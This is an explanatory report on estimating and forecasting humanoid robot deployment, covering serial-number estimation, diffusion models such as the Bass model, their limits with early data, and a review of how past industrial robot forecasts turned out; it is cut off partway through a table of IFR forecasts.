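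Outsiders can sometimes estimate production from the serial numbers on the robots they see. If a maker numbers its robots consecutively from 1, and an observer sees k of them at random, the highest number seen, m, gives this estimate of the total, N:

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The highest serial number seen is almost always below the highest one made. On average, the difference is about the same as the typical gap between the serial numbers seen, so the formula adds one such gap. With five robots seen and a highest serial number of 4,000, the estimate is 4,000 × 1.2 − 1 = 4,799, or about 4,800.

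A sample of five robots leaves a lot of uncertainty. The total can't be below 4,000, and the 95% upper limit is about 7,300. If the observer had seen 20 robots with the same highest number, the upper limit would fall to about 4,650. Trade-show photographs and customers' videos could provide a sample that large, if the numbers are legible.

Estimating production from serial numbers has worked even when manufacturers kept their output secret. Allied analysts used this method on captured German tanks in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared the results with German records. For August 1942, the serial-number estimate was 327 tanks and the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550, while actual production was 342.

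Estimating production from serial numbers works only if the maker numbers its robots consecutively from 1. If the numbering started at 1,001, a robot numbered 4,000 is the 3,000th, and the estimate based on it as the highest number falls to about 3,600. A maker may also include the model, year or factory in the number, or skip numbers to confuse competitors. The sample can also be biased, because five robots at one exhibition may all come from the same batch.

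Some errors in estimating production from serial numbers affect the estimated total more than the growth rate. If a maker uses only every second number, the estimate is twice the true total, but two estimates made six months apart still give the right growth rate. The method can't show what happened to the robots after they were made, because unused humanoids have serial numbers too.

Parts shipments can also help estimate how many robots are being built. Each moving joint needs a motor and usually a gearbox, so the supply of these parts limits how many robots a maker can build. The AgiBot humanoid in the American customs ruling has 40 degrees of freedom, meaning 40 independent movements. If a supplier shipped 400,000 joint units, they would be enough for 10,000 robots that needed 40 each, or 20,000 simpler robots that needed 20. However, suppliers also sell units as spare parts, and may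 sell the same units to makers of robot dogs. Parts ship before the robots are built, so shipment figures are available early but may include parts for robots that nobody ends up buying.

Job advertisements appear within days and can show how a company uses its robots. A warehouse that hires technicians to maintain humanoids probably has some, and repeated advertisements for remote operators suggest that the robots still need people. But one advertisement may cover a single post or fifty, and companies also advertise for projects they later cancel. Job advertisements are therefore better evidence of whether a site is active than of how many robots it has.

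### What humanoids do after delivery

Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to either entertainment and performances or research and data collection. Another 19% went to service and guidance jobs, such as those in shops, and the remaining 18% went to manufacturing and logistics. The service category also includes some data collection, since Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies and other shops as important training grounds.

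SAG puts the share of industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier according to TechNode. This seems inconsistent with Counterpoint's data, in which service, manufacturing and logistics make up only 37%. The two figures could both be right if SAG counts robots that dance at paid events as commercial. In that case, the share of humanoids doing ordinary work would be about half of SAG's figure.

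Public venues seem to be becoming more important. In the newest figures, Counterpoint found that most third-quarter growth came from places where robots serve consumers, such as parks and shops (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Some of these robots may do lasting work as guides or shop assistants. Others may attract visitors mainly because humanoids are still unusual, and that appeal will weaken as they become common.

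Measurements of robots' actual work are rare and come mostly from their makers. According to a sponsored headline on The Robot Report's website, six AgiBot robots completed 1,730 tasks in a 24-hour trial at a Shanghai convenience store, an average of one task per robot every five minutes. The headline doesn't define a task, and a single day is too short to show how often the robots break down.

Figure ran a longer trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. The running time equals about 125 ten-hour shifts, which is enough to uncover many faults but is very little labour for a car factory.

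Repeat purchases would be the best sign of lasting demand, because a customer who orders more robots after a year of use has found them worth the money. The trackers' public figures don't separate first orders from repeat orders. They also don't show how many rental robots are rented out on a given day, which matters because a rental company with idle robots is unlikely to buy more.

The mix of customers can change a forecast considerably. Counterpoint expects about 50,000 shipments in 2026. Suppose 37% of them go to service, manufacturing and logistics, as in the first half, and sales for these uses double each year. If sales for entertainment, research and data collection also doubled, the market would reach 400,000 in 2029. If they stayed flat, total shipments would grow by only 37% in 2027, then faster as service, manufacturing and logistics came to make up most of the market, reaching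 about 180,000 in 2029.

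## Diffusion models and what early data can tell them

Forecasting from a count of robots requires a rule for how the number will grow. Diffusion models provide such a rule by describing how N, the number adopted so far, rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, M. Marketing researchers have used these models for more than fifty years, and the models often fit completed sales histories well. They are much less reliable for products with only two or three years of meaningful sales, such as humanoids.

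### Three equations for an S-curve

The logistic model starts from imitation. Suppose each robot in use leads to r more sales a year, because other buyers see it working. N robots then lead to rN sales. As the market fills, a share N/M of the potential buyers already have a robot, so only the remaining share can respond:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

The left-hand side is the rate at which N rises, which is yearly sales. While N is much smaller than M, the bracket is close to 1 and N grows exponentially at the rate r. Sales peak when half the potential buyers have bought.

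In the Gompertz model, growth slows down sooner:

dN/dt = rN ln(M/N)

Each time N doubles, the proportional growth rate falls by the same amount, about 0.69r, so it declines from the start. Sales peak when N reaches about 37% of the ceiling, and N then approaches the ceiling slowly.

Neither model can explain the first sale, because zero robots attract zero imitators. Frank Bass solved this problem in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by adding people who buy without anyone's example:

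dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The second bracket is the number of potential buyers who haven't bought yet, and the first is the rate at which each of them buys. That rate has a fixed part, p, for people who buy on their own initiative, and a part that rises towards q as more people own the product. Researchers call p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic model with r = q.

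Multiplying out the brackets shows how sales depend on N:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

If q is larger than p, sales first rise with N and then fall. The maximum is at N = M(q − p)/2q, which is just under half the ceiling when q is much larger than p. To find out when that happens, *Some Dynamic Market Models* (2015) moves everything that contains N to one side of the equation and integrates. If nobody owns the product at the start, the result is

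N = M(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting N to its value at the maximum gives the time of peak sales:

t* = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

Suppose p is 0.002, q is 0.5 and the ceiling, M, is 10 million robots. Sales start at 20,000 a year (p × M) and peak at about 1.26 million a year, 11 years after launch (ln(q/p) / (p + q) = 5.52 / 0.502). These values of p and q are fairly typical, as the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. If p were ten times smaller, the peak would come almost five years later.

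Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But he used historical data, so this doesn't show how well the model would have done in a product's first few years.

### Why early sales don't reveal the ceiling

While N is small compared with M, the last term of the multiplied-out equation is negligible, which leaves

dN/dt ≈ pM + (q − p)N

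From early sales, a forecaster can estimate the starting level, pM, and the growth rate, q − p. The ceiling, M, appears only in the product pM. Early sales are therefore almost the same in a market with a ceiling a hundred times higher and a p a hundred times smaller. The two curves below both start at 10,000 sales a year and have a q − p of 0.7, so sales roughly double every year at first.

| Years after launch | Total sold, ceiling of 10 million | Total sold, ceiling of 1 billion | Difference |
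|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,500 | 14,500 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 43,600 | 43,600 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 217,000 | 221,000 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 865,000 | 938,000 | 8% |
| 8 | 2.8 million | 3.8 million | 37% |
| 10 | 6.1 million | 15.4 million | 2.5-fold |
| 15 | 9.8 million | 342 million | 35-fold |
| 20 | 10 million | 945 million | 95-fold |

Even in the sixth year, the gap between the two curves is smaller than the gap between IDC's and Counterpoint's counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026. The ceiling hardly matters for a forecast of the next three or four years, but after fifteen years it matters more than anything else. It has less effect on when sales peak, since raising it a hundredfold moves the peak from 9.3 years to 15.9.

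A forecaster can start to estimate the ceiling once growth slows. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) rearranges the logistic equation to show how:

M = N × (early growth rate) ÷ (early growth rate − current growth rate)

If growth hasn't slowed, the formula divides by zero and gives no finite ceiling. If it has slowed only a little, the ceiling depends on a tiny difference between two uncertain numbers. The trackers' counts add up to nearly 60,000 humanoids sold from 2024 to September 2026. Suppose the early growth rate was 0.70, or 2.01-fold a year. The ceiling is 4.2 million if the rate has fallen to 0.69, or 1.99-fold, but 840,000 if it has fallen to 0.65, or 1.92-fold. No tracker can measure growth precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

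The answer also depends on which equation the forecaster chooses. If the total is growing fourfold a year at 40,000 robots and threefold a year at 80,000, a logistic curve fitted to those two growth rates gives a ceiling of about 230,000, while a Gompertz curve gives 1.1 million. Neither figure is a meaningful estimate of the ceiling if growth slowed for a temporary reason, such as a shortage of gearboxes.

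Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that better statistical methods can't remove this difficulty. They assumed that the Bass model is exactly right, that the forecaster already knows the growth rate, and that the records show exactly when each customer bought. Even then, the time between two early purchases is almost the same whatever the ceiling, so each purchase gives very little information about it. A reliable estimate needs more than roughly M^(2/3) purchases, where M is the ceiling, which is about 46,000 for a ceiling of 10 million and one million for a ceiling of a billion. For products that spread mainly by imitation, sales don't reach this number until about two thirds of the time to the peak has passed.

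Humanoid sales have passed 46,000, but a forecaster still couldn't confirm a ceiling of 10 million, because the real data are far from ideal. The trackers publish half-yearly totals that differ by 10% to 30%, and nobody knows whether humanoid sales follow the Bass model.

The growth rate is much easier to estimate from early data than the ceiling on adoption. Baek and her colleagues tested this on American records of flu-like illness, which spreads in a similar way to new products. Two thirds of the way to the peak of an outbreak, about half of their forecasts of its size were wrong by more than 50%. When they supplied the final size of the affected population and estimated only the growth rate, nearly 90% of the forecasts were within 50%. Outside information about the ceiling therefore improves a forecast more than another year of early sales data.

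Another reason for doubt is that early buyers may behave differently from later ones. If they do, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out, early data contain no information about the point where growth starts to slow or the final level. Fitting a logistic curve will still produce a ceiling, but the paper calls the result "spurious certainty". Most humanoids sold so far have gone to laboratories, performers and data-collection centres, whose purchases reveal little about how many robots warehouses or families will eventually want.

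### Estimates that change with each new year of data

*The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketing students, says that four observations are enough to run the regression that fits a Bass curve, but the resulting estimates may not be reliable.

Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied the model in several countries and found that its estimates were unstable when data were limited. It also systematically predicted peak sales too early. In 1986, Srinivasan and Mason proposed fitting the curve by nonlinear regression, partly because an earlier method had seriously understated the uncertainty in its estimates. According to later accounts, their approach needs at least eight years of data. Humanoid sales were negligible before 2024, so by that standard the first usable estimate would come in the early 2030s.

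Nonlinear regression became the standard method, but it has biases of its own. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations as they added later observations. Each 10% increase in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, lowered q by about 10% and raised p by about 15%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the total already sold.

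They then simulated sales that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, and found similar drift. Under realistic conditions, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. In the earlier example with p at 0.002 and q at 0.5, errors of that size would move the predicted peak from 11 years after launch to about 9. This would help explain why Heeler and Hustad's predicted peaks came too early.

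A forecaster can't simply add 20% to every fitted ceiling. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether a product's sales curve leans towards its early or its late years. A more flexible model may not help either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien used one for six of the innovations, the estimates drifted even more.

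These findings suggest caution about recent humanoid growth. Early in a Bass curve, yearly sales grow by a factor of e^(q−p). Typical values of q, from 0.38 to 0.53, correspond to growth of about 46% to 70% a year. Humanoid shipments are growing about 2.8-fold a year by Counterpoint's and IDC's counts. That would require a q of roughly 1.03, about twice the top of the typical range. Humanoids may be spreading twice as fast as most earlier products, but government programmes, falling prices and a surge of new makers can also raise sales for a few years. In a Bass model fitted to that period, the whole increase would appear as imitation.

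### How biased counts distort the curve

If every published count is c times the true number, multiplying both sides of the Bass equation by c gives the same equation for the published count, with the same p and q but a ceiling of cM instead of M. The fitted curve therefore has the right growth rate and date of peak sales, and only its height is wrong. Baek and colleagues proved the equivalent result for epidemics in which doctors detect a constant fraction of infections.

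If the forecaster takes the market's ceiling from a source other than the deployment data, such as the number of warehouse jobs, inflated counts make the market seem closer to that ceiling than it is. The whole forecast curve then shifts earlier, though only by months when sales double every year.

A changing bias distorts a forecast much more than a constant one. Suppose counts are accurate today, but in two years they are 1.5 times the true number because makers exaggerate more or trackers start including cheaper machines. The square root of 1.5 is about 1.22, so the error inflates the yearly growth factor by about 22%. A market that doubles every year then seems to grow 2.45-fold a year. A forecaster who extends that rate for ten years will overestimate yearly sales by a factor of 7.6, on top of the error in the starting count.

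The exaggeration will eventually stop growing. If counts then stay 1.5 times too high, reported growth falls from 2.45-fold to 2-fold a year even though the market hasn't changed. In a logistic model, this slowdown would mean that the market is filling up. The ceiling formula, applied to those two growth rates, gives a limit of only 4.4 times the current total. The same bias can therefore make forecasts far too high while it is growing and far too low once it levels off.

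Better counting can also create false growth. Omdia's first estimate of Unitree's 2025 shipments was about 1,300 too low. A tracker that missed those robots in 2025 but counted all of Unitree's shipments in 2026 would overstate the company's growth by about 30%.

### A curve fitted to a forecast

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, fitted several growth curves to humanoid numbers from 2025 to 2050. Almost all of those numbers come from a forecast. The series starts with an estimate of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and ends with one billion in 2050, in line with a Morgan Stanley projection. To fill in the years between, the researchers scaled up the bank's scenario for the United States so that it ended at one billion. That scenario rises from 40,000 humanoids in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050, so the scaled version has about 640,000 humanoids worldwide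 in 2030.

They made every curve pass through the first and last points and compared how closely each followed the twelve points in the series. They measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows these errors as ordinary ratios.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.2-fold |
| Logistic | 59% |
| Gompertz | 21% |
| Their equation, simpler version | 10% |
| Their equation, full version | 3% |

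The 3% error shows only that a flexible equation can reproduce the timing in Morgan Stanley's scenario, because the points come from that scenario and not from observations. Zaccone and his co-authors acknowledge this, describing the fit as "not evidence of predictive accuracy". For the same reason, the Gompertz curve's advantage over the logistic shows only that growth in the scenario slows gradually.

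The result depends largely on the chosen endpoints, especially the assumption of one billion robots in 2050. Growing from 10,000 to one billion in 25 years requires an average of 58% a year, whatever curve connects the two numbers. Starting from 20,000, which is closer to the trackers' totals for 2025, lowers the average only to 54%.

Their equation implies about 34,000 humanoids one year after the starting date, but the trackers' counts reached nearly 60,000 by September 2026. This rough comparison doesn't prove the equation wrong, because the researchers count only working, general-purpose humanoids in use, and many of those shipped are small, idle or made for a single purpose. Their series also seems to grow slowly compared with IDC's forecast that makers will ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 alone.

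Zaccone and colleagues extended their curve to 2100 and got about 4 billion humanoids, compared with 10.2 billion people. For humanoids to outnumber people by then, they would have to help build more humanoids. Robots can sustain their numbers this way only if the average robot contributes at least one new robot during its working life. In one illustration, robots last ten years and ordinary factories keep producing too. Each robot would then have to contribute about 0.13 new robots a year for humanoids to match people in number by 2100.

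The researchers also tried 4,096 combinations of assumptions to see which assumptions most affected that threshold. Service life had the largest effect, with a correlation of −0.68. The number of humanoids in 2025, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000, had almost none, at −0.09. The weak effect fits the general pattern that today's count matters little in a long forecast, but it arises partly because they chose the 2050 figure separately each time, so an error in the 2025 count couldn't affect it.

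Forecasters of automated cars have used a similar approach. Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) had too little sales history to fit a Bass curve for *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*. They set p at 0.002, based on earlier studies of cars, and adjusted q until the curve passed through deployment levels from published forecasts. They then used seven experts' comments on this main scenario to create a slower and a faster one. The Bass equation makes the scenarios smooth and consistent, but the speed of adoption comes from the published forecasts and the experts.

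### Borrowing from other products

A forecaster who can't estimate a product's ceiling from its own sales needs another source of information. One common method is analogy, which assumes that a new product will follow the path of an older one. It can work well when the cases are closely similar. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Baek and her colleagues used American regions where infections had already peaked to estimate the eventual size of outbreaks in regions where they were still rising. Their forecasts were much better than ones based on each region's own data. But the regions all faced the same disease, and no earlier product resembles a humanoid that closely.

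The choice of analogy can change a forecast more than any dispute about current shipments. Counterpoint expects about 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026.

| Assumed growth from 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Typical product, q = 0.38 | about 230,000 |
| Typical product, q = 0.53 | about 420,000 |
| Recent humanoid growth, 2.8-fold a year | about 3.1 million |

IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 for that year falls between what the growth rate of typical products would give and what the recent growth rate would give. To reach it, shipments would have to almost double each year.

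The typical values probably come mostly from successful products, because a product that fails soon after launch leaves too little data to fit. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) lists this missing evidence on failures among the main weaknesses of analogies, along with the lack of clear rules for choosing them. A forecaster who compares home humanoids with smartphones has already assumed that the robots will succeed. A fairer set of analogies would include household robots that families stopped buying.

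The technologies being compared should also be at a similar stage of growth. Waymo's fleet doubled about every eight months in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of industrial robots takes about seven years to double. Driverless taxis are at the start of their growth curve, and industrial robots are decades into theirs. Humanoids in 2026 are therefore better compared with industrial robots when there were only tens of thousands of them than with industrial robots in 2025. The buyers should also be similar, since a car factory chooses a machine by what it saves, while a family may buy one for company.

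Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the longer consumer durables took to get from development to launch, the lower their p and the later their sales peak. Including this "incubation time" significantly improved early forecasts. Engineers built humanoids for decades before anyone sold them in large numbers, which suggests a late peak. But that history may be misleading if modern AI has made the humanoid a new product.

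Vartanova and her colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single analogy by using many products. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned. Participants also rated technologies they knew on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment and ease of use. The researchers later collected the same kinds of ratings from two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They then predicted ownership of each technology from its ratings and its age, using a formula fitted to the other 64.

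| Method | Average error in predicted ownership (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Years since launch only | 14.4 |
| With people's ratings | 12.0 |
| With GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| With Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The AI models may have had an unfair advantage because they gave their ratings in 2026, when it was already public knowledge which products had become common. The researchers compared older and newer versions of the models and found no sign that this information had affected the ratings. But they couldn't run this comparison on the 65 technologies themselves, because even the older versions' training data included how those had fared.

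The ratings didn't help predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025. A formula using only a technology's age and its 2022 ownership had an average error of 2.56 points, and adding ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. The test was weak because most of the technologies were well established and their ownership barely changed in three years. Still, forecasting how fast robots will spread requires information about timing, which these ratings didn't provide.

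Vartanova and colleagues also used the ratings to predict ownership of two humanoids in 2027. For the 1X Neo, a home robot, they got 1.04% with Claude's ratings and 0.44% with GPT's. For Unitree's R1, they got 0.36% and 0.17%. If the Neo shares applied to all of the roughly 130 million US households, Americans would own between about 570,000 and 1.4 million Neos. That is very unlikely, because makers worldwide will probably ship only about 50,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026. The researchers caution that their results describe only the people in their sample. The method's average error of at least seven points is also too large to distinguish 1% ownership from almost none, and the method doesn't account for how many robots the maker can build.

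### Where robots depart from the equations

The basic Bass model describes first purchases and assumes that each customer buys one unit. But a warehouse might buy one robot to test and later order 500. The later order depends on how well the first robot worked, and much less on what other companies have bought. If a forecaster fits the model to total shipments, a few large repeat orders can look like rapid imitation across the economy. A better method would be to forecast how many sites will use robots and how many robots each will need, then multiply the two. This requires data on robots per site, like the data the US Census Bureau collected from factories in 2018.

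Some customers will also stop using their robots. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe a version of the Bass model with an extra term, −μN, where μ is the share of users who stop each year. If p is negligible, q is 0.7 and a fifth of users stop each year, the early growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 a year and adoption levels off at 71% of M. Shipment data can't show this, because the total still includes robots that are no longer used.

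Replacement purchases can keep total sales from falling much after first purchases peak. In the example with a ceiling of 10 million, first purchases peak at 1.26 million a year and then fall towards zero, but if robots last five years, owners will eventually buy two million replacements a year. Replacements matter less during rapid growth. When sales double every year and robots last three years, replacements make up only an eighth of sales, and because that share stays constant, it doesn't distort the growth rate. Owners may also replace working robots early when new models come out, and Langrené and his colleagues describe extensions of the Bass model that treat each generation of a product separately.

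Falling prices can speed up adoption or raise the ceiling on how many customers eventually buy. One extension of the Bass model multiplies the buying rate by a factor that depends on price changes. Another, which the review *Forecasting* (2020) describes, lets the ceiling change over time as knowledge of the product spreads. *Beyond diffusion* treats affordability, rather than imitation, as the main driver of adoption. If price holds buyers back, early sales are a poor guide to the customers who will buy once a robot costs half as much.

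How quickly costs will fall is also uncertain. Duboz and colleagues assumed that the cost of automated driving equipment would fall by 20% each time production doubled. Unitree's accounts suggest a slower decline for humanoids. Its total humanoid sales rose from 417 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, while its average production cost per robot fell from about 80,000 to 61,000 yuan, a fall of about 7% per doubling. The average price fell faster, by about 11% per doubling. Both figures cover only one year, in which Unitree's mix of models also changed, so they are weak evidence about the long-term trend.

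Supply limits can hide demand altogether. In the Bass model, everyone who wants the product can get it. If customers have to wait, sales growth shows how fast factories are expanding. For example, if 100,000 customers are waiting for robots, few new orders arrive, and annual capacity starts at 10,000 and doubles each year, sales will be 10,000 in the first year, 20,000 in the second and 40,000 in the third. In the fourth year factories could build 80,000 robots, but only 30,000 of the original customers are still waiting. After that, sales depend on new orders alone, and no one could have predicted the drop from the first three years of sales.

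Most evidence so far suggests that demand limits humanoid sales more than supply does. At the end of 2025, UBTECH's capacity to build full-size humanoids far exceeded its sales, and Unitree also built more robots than it sold. UBTECH's U1 companion robot may be an exception, because it has a large order book. If many buyers have to wait until 2027, the U1's 2026 sales will reflect how many UBTECH could build, and its orders, minus cancellations, will be a better measure of demand.

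## How past robot forecasts turned out

Since about 1980, forecasters have published robot numbers for specific future years, so many of their forecasts can be compared with what happened. If we divide the forecast by the outcome, a ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the actual number of robots, and a ratio below 1 means it was too low. American forecasts from the early 1980s were very inaccurate, while most of IFR's recent ones came within 20% of the outcome.

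### American forecasts for 1990

Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, collected forecasts of how many industrial robots would be at work in the United States in 1990. They estimated that about 7,000 were at work at the end of 1982. The forecasters included Joseph Engelberger, who ran the leading robot maker Unimation, the investment analysts Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron, and the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association. The University of Michigan and a society of manufacturing engineers had also run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds to move towards a consensus.

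The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in September that the country had 37,000 industrial robots. The table uses that number as the outcome, which slightly favours the forecasters because it dates from some months after 1990.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Robots expected in 1990 | Ratio to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelberger | 1980 | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Aron | 1981 | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
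| Robot Institute of America | 1981 | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Conigliaro | 1982 | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Michigan Delphi survey | 1982 | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 1983 | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |

Every forecast was too high, including the one by Hunt and Hunt, who wrote their book partly to correct exaggerated claims. The United States reached the bottom of their forecast range about four years late. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives the trade association's estimate of 53,000 robots in January 1995. The country reached the highest forecasts about 15 years late. Assembly's *robotics industry had a record 2005* puts the total at about 158,000.

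Forecasts of yearly sales were even further off, ranging from about 21,600 to 40,000 robots for 1990. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, new orders in the third quarter of that year came to 1,236, a yearly rate of roughly 4,900. The sales forecasts were about four to eight times too high. The error was larger for sales than for the stock because the forecasters expected most of the growth at the end of the decade.

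The count of robots in 1982 was reasonably good, but the assumed growth rates were too high. Hunt and Hunt assumed growth of 30% to 40% a year and Engelberger 35%, while the actual rate was about 22%. Over eight years, growing at 35% instead of 22% makes the total more than twice as large. Hunt and Hunt gave a range because they knew how much the growth rate affected the total. They calculated that there would be 55,470 robots in 1990 at 30% growth and 100,354 at 40%, but the actual rate was below both.

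Hunt and Hunt's own book contained a better forecast. To put the excitement about robots in perspective, they looked up how fast two earlier technologies had spread in the United States. Digital computers had grown in number by about 25% a year, and numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed cutting instructions, by about 15%. Starting from 7,000 robots, the computer rate gives about 42,000 robots in 1990 and the machine tool rate about 21,000. The estimate based on computers is within 13% of the actual number, closer than any forecast in the table.

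The forecasters correctly predicted that the number of robots would grow but misjudged how fast. A forecast of no change would have been worse than all of theirs. It assumes that the country would still have had 7,000 robots in 1990, when the actual total was 5.3 times that number.

Some forecasts from the period are hard to score. Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University asked companies that used robots how many jobs robots could take over, and 16 answered. According to Hunt and Hunt, Ayres and Miller concluded that the robots of the day could theoretically replace about 1 million of America's 8 million factory operators, and that robots with simple touch or vision could replace 3 million. They expected this to take at least 20 years, and thought it "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operators by 2025.

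That has not happened. IFR's density figure for 2024 implies that American factories had about 400,000 industrial robots. Hunt and Hunt assumed that each robot would eliminate about two jobs, so that many robots would have eliminated about 800,000, or a tenth of the operators' jobs that existed when Ayres and Miller wrote. But Ayres and Miller described what was technically possible and gave no firm date, so their forecast can't really be called wrong.

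In *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, cited a forecast that automation sales would grow from under $5 billion to $20–30 billion by 1990. The forecast covered design software and machine tools as well as robots, so robot counts alone can't show whether it was right.

### Why the forecasts of the 1980s were too high

The forecasters relied heavily on carmakers, the main users of robots. General Motors alone planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, and expected to install almost two thirds of these after 1985. But orders from the motor industry dropped after 1986, according to the U.S. Commerce Department. Robot makers that depended on carmakers cut their investment, and large firms such as Westinghouse left the business.

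William Tanner and William Adolfson forecast robot use in the North American car industry under four sets of assumptions. Their most cautious forecast, which assumed weak car sales and strong foreign competition, was 18,500 robots in 1990, and their most optimistic was 35,700. The optimistic forecast for this one industry nearly equals the number of robots that all American industries had in 1991.

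General Motors' plan also assumed that robots would become capable of assembly work. The company had 17 assembly robots in 1980 and wanted 5,000 by 1990, which would have made assembly the most common use of its robots. But the robots of the time could not detect whether they were holding the right part, and they failed if a part arrived in the wrong position. Hunt and Hunt reported that robots couldn't yet do most assembly work consistently at a reasonable cost, although trade magazines implied that engineers would soon solve the problem.

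The price of a robot was less than half the cost of installing it, so a forecaster who expected cheaper robots to bring in many new customers was considering only part of the cost. Tanner and Adolfson priced a typical single robot for loading machines at $55,000 and the complete installation at $125,000. The difference covered conveyors, grippers, safety rails, programming and lost production. In a welding system with 12 robots, the robots made up 34% of a $2.5 million bill. Halving the price of the robots would therefore have cut the cost of the single-robot installation by 22% and that of the welding system by 17%.

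The Commerce Department's report gives further reasons. Many early American robots were too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistic gains in productivity. American manufacturers could hire unskilled workers for less than a robot cost, while employers in Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of labour. Much of the machinery in older American factories was hard to combine with robots.

The choice of experts may have mattered too. Between 36 and 60 people took part in the Michigan survey, and as many as 90% of them worked for companies that used robots. They knew the technology well, but firms that had already bought robots were probably more enthusiastic about them than the thousands of firms that had not.

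Changing definitions of a robot make it uncertain how far off the forecast was. The trade association counted 4,700 American robots at the end of 1981 and estimated that they were about 20% of the world total, which implies about 23,500 worldwide. The U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC) counted about 50,000 in 1982, excluding communist countries. The number of robots is unlikely to have doubled in a year, so the two bodies probably counted different machines. Japan's robot association used a much broader definition than the American one.

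The trade association's forecast is the fairest to score because the association also made the later estimates, so a difference in definitions can't explain the error. It expected at least 75,000 robots in 1990, but five years later it estimated that there were only 53,000.

### Eleven years without growth

World sales of industrial robots peaked at more than 80,000 in 1990 and had fallen to 53,000 by 1993, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*. They recovered to almost 99,000 in 2000, then fell to 78,100 in 2001, slightly below the 1990 level. Between 2001 and 2025, they rose almost eightfold. A forecaster who applied the growth rate from either period to the other would have been badly wrong.

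The United Nations, which ran the main world survey of robots at the time, did not foresee the downturn of 2001. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* gives the UN's estimate of 743,000 robots in operation at the end of 1999 and its forecast of 892,000 for the end of 2003. The UN later put the 2003 total at about 800,000. Forecasts of the total tend to look accurate because most of the robots they count are already in operation when the forecast is made. This one was only about 11% too high, but the increase it predicted, 149,000 robots, was more than twice the actual increase.

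IFR's *WR Industrial Robots 2020 Chapter 1* (2020) reports a break in the Japanese data between 2000 and 2001, when Japan adopted the international definition. Japan had more robots than any other country, so the change in counting may explain some of the missing growth in this comparison.

### IFR's outlooks, edition by edition

IFR publishes its yearbook each autumn with final figures for the previous year and usually a forecast for the current year and the next three. These forecasts are the best record for judging robot forecasting, because the same organization makes them and counts the results under a nearly constant definition.

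Sources differ slightly on the 2018 edition's forecast of installations in 2021. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION reported about 630,000, IFR's president wrote 625,000 in a newsletter (IFR, 2018), and IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018) gives "over 600,000". These look like roundings of the same forecast. The table uses 630,000.

The 2019 edition of IFR's *World Robotics* forecast 421,000 robot installations for 2019, according to Müller's *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan drives global industrial robot*, and 584,000 for 2022, according to Drives & Controls. The 2021 edition forecast 435,000 for 2021 and 500,000 for 2024. A slide in *World Robotics 2022* (IFR, 2022) has the most complete set, with a number for every year to 2025. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2023) forecast more than 590,000 for 2023 and 600,000 for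 2024. The 2025 edition forecast 575,000 for 2025.

| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 526,000 | 1.20 |
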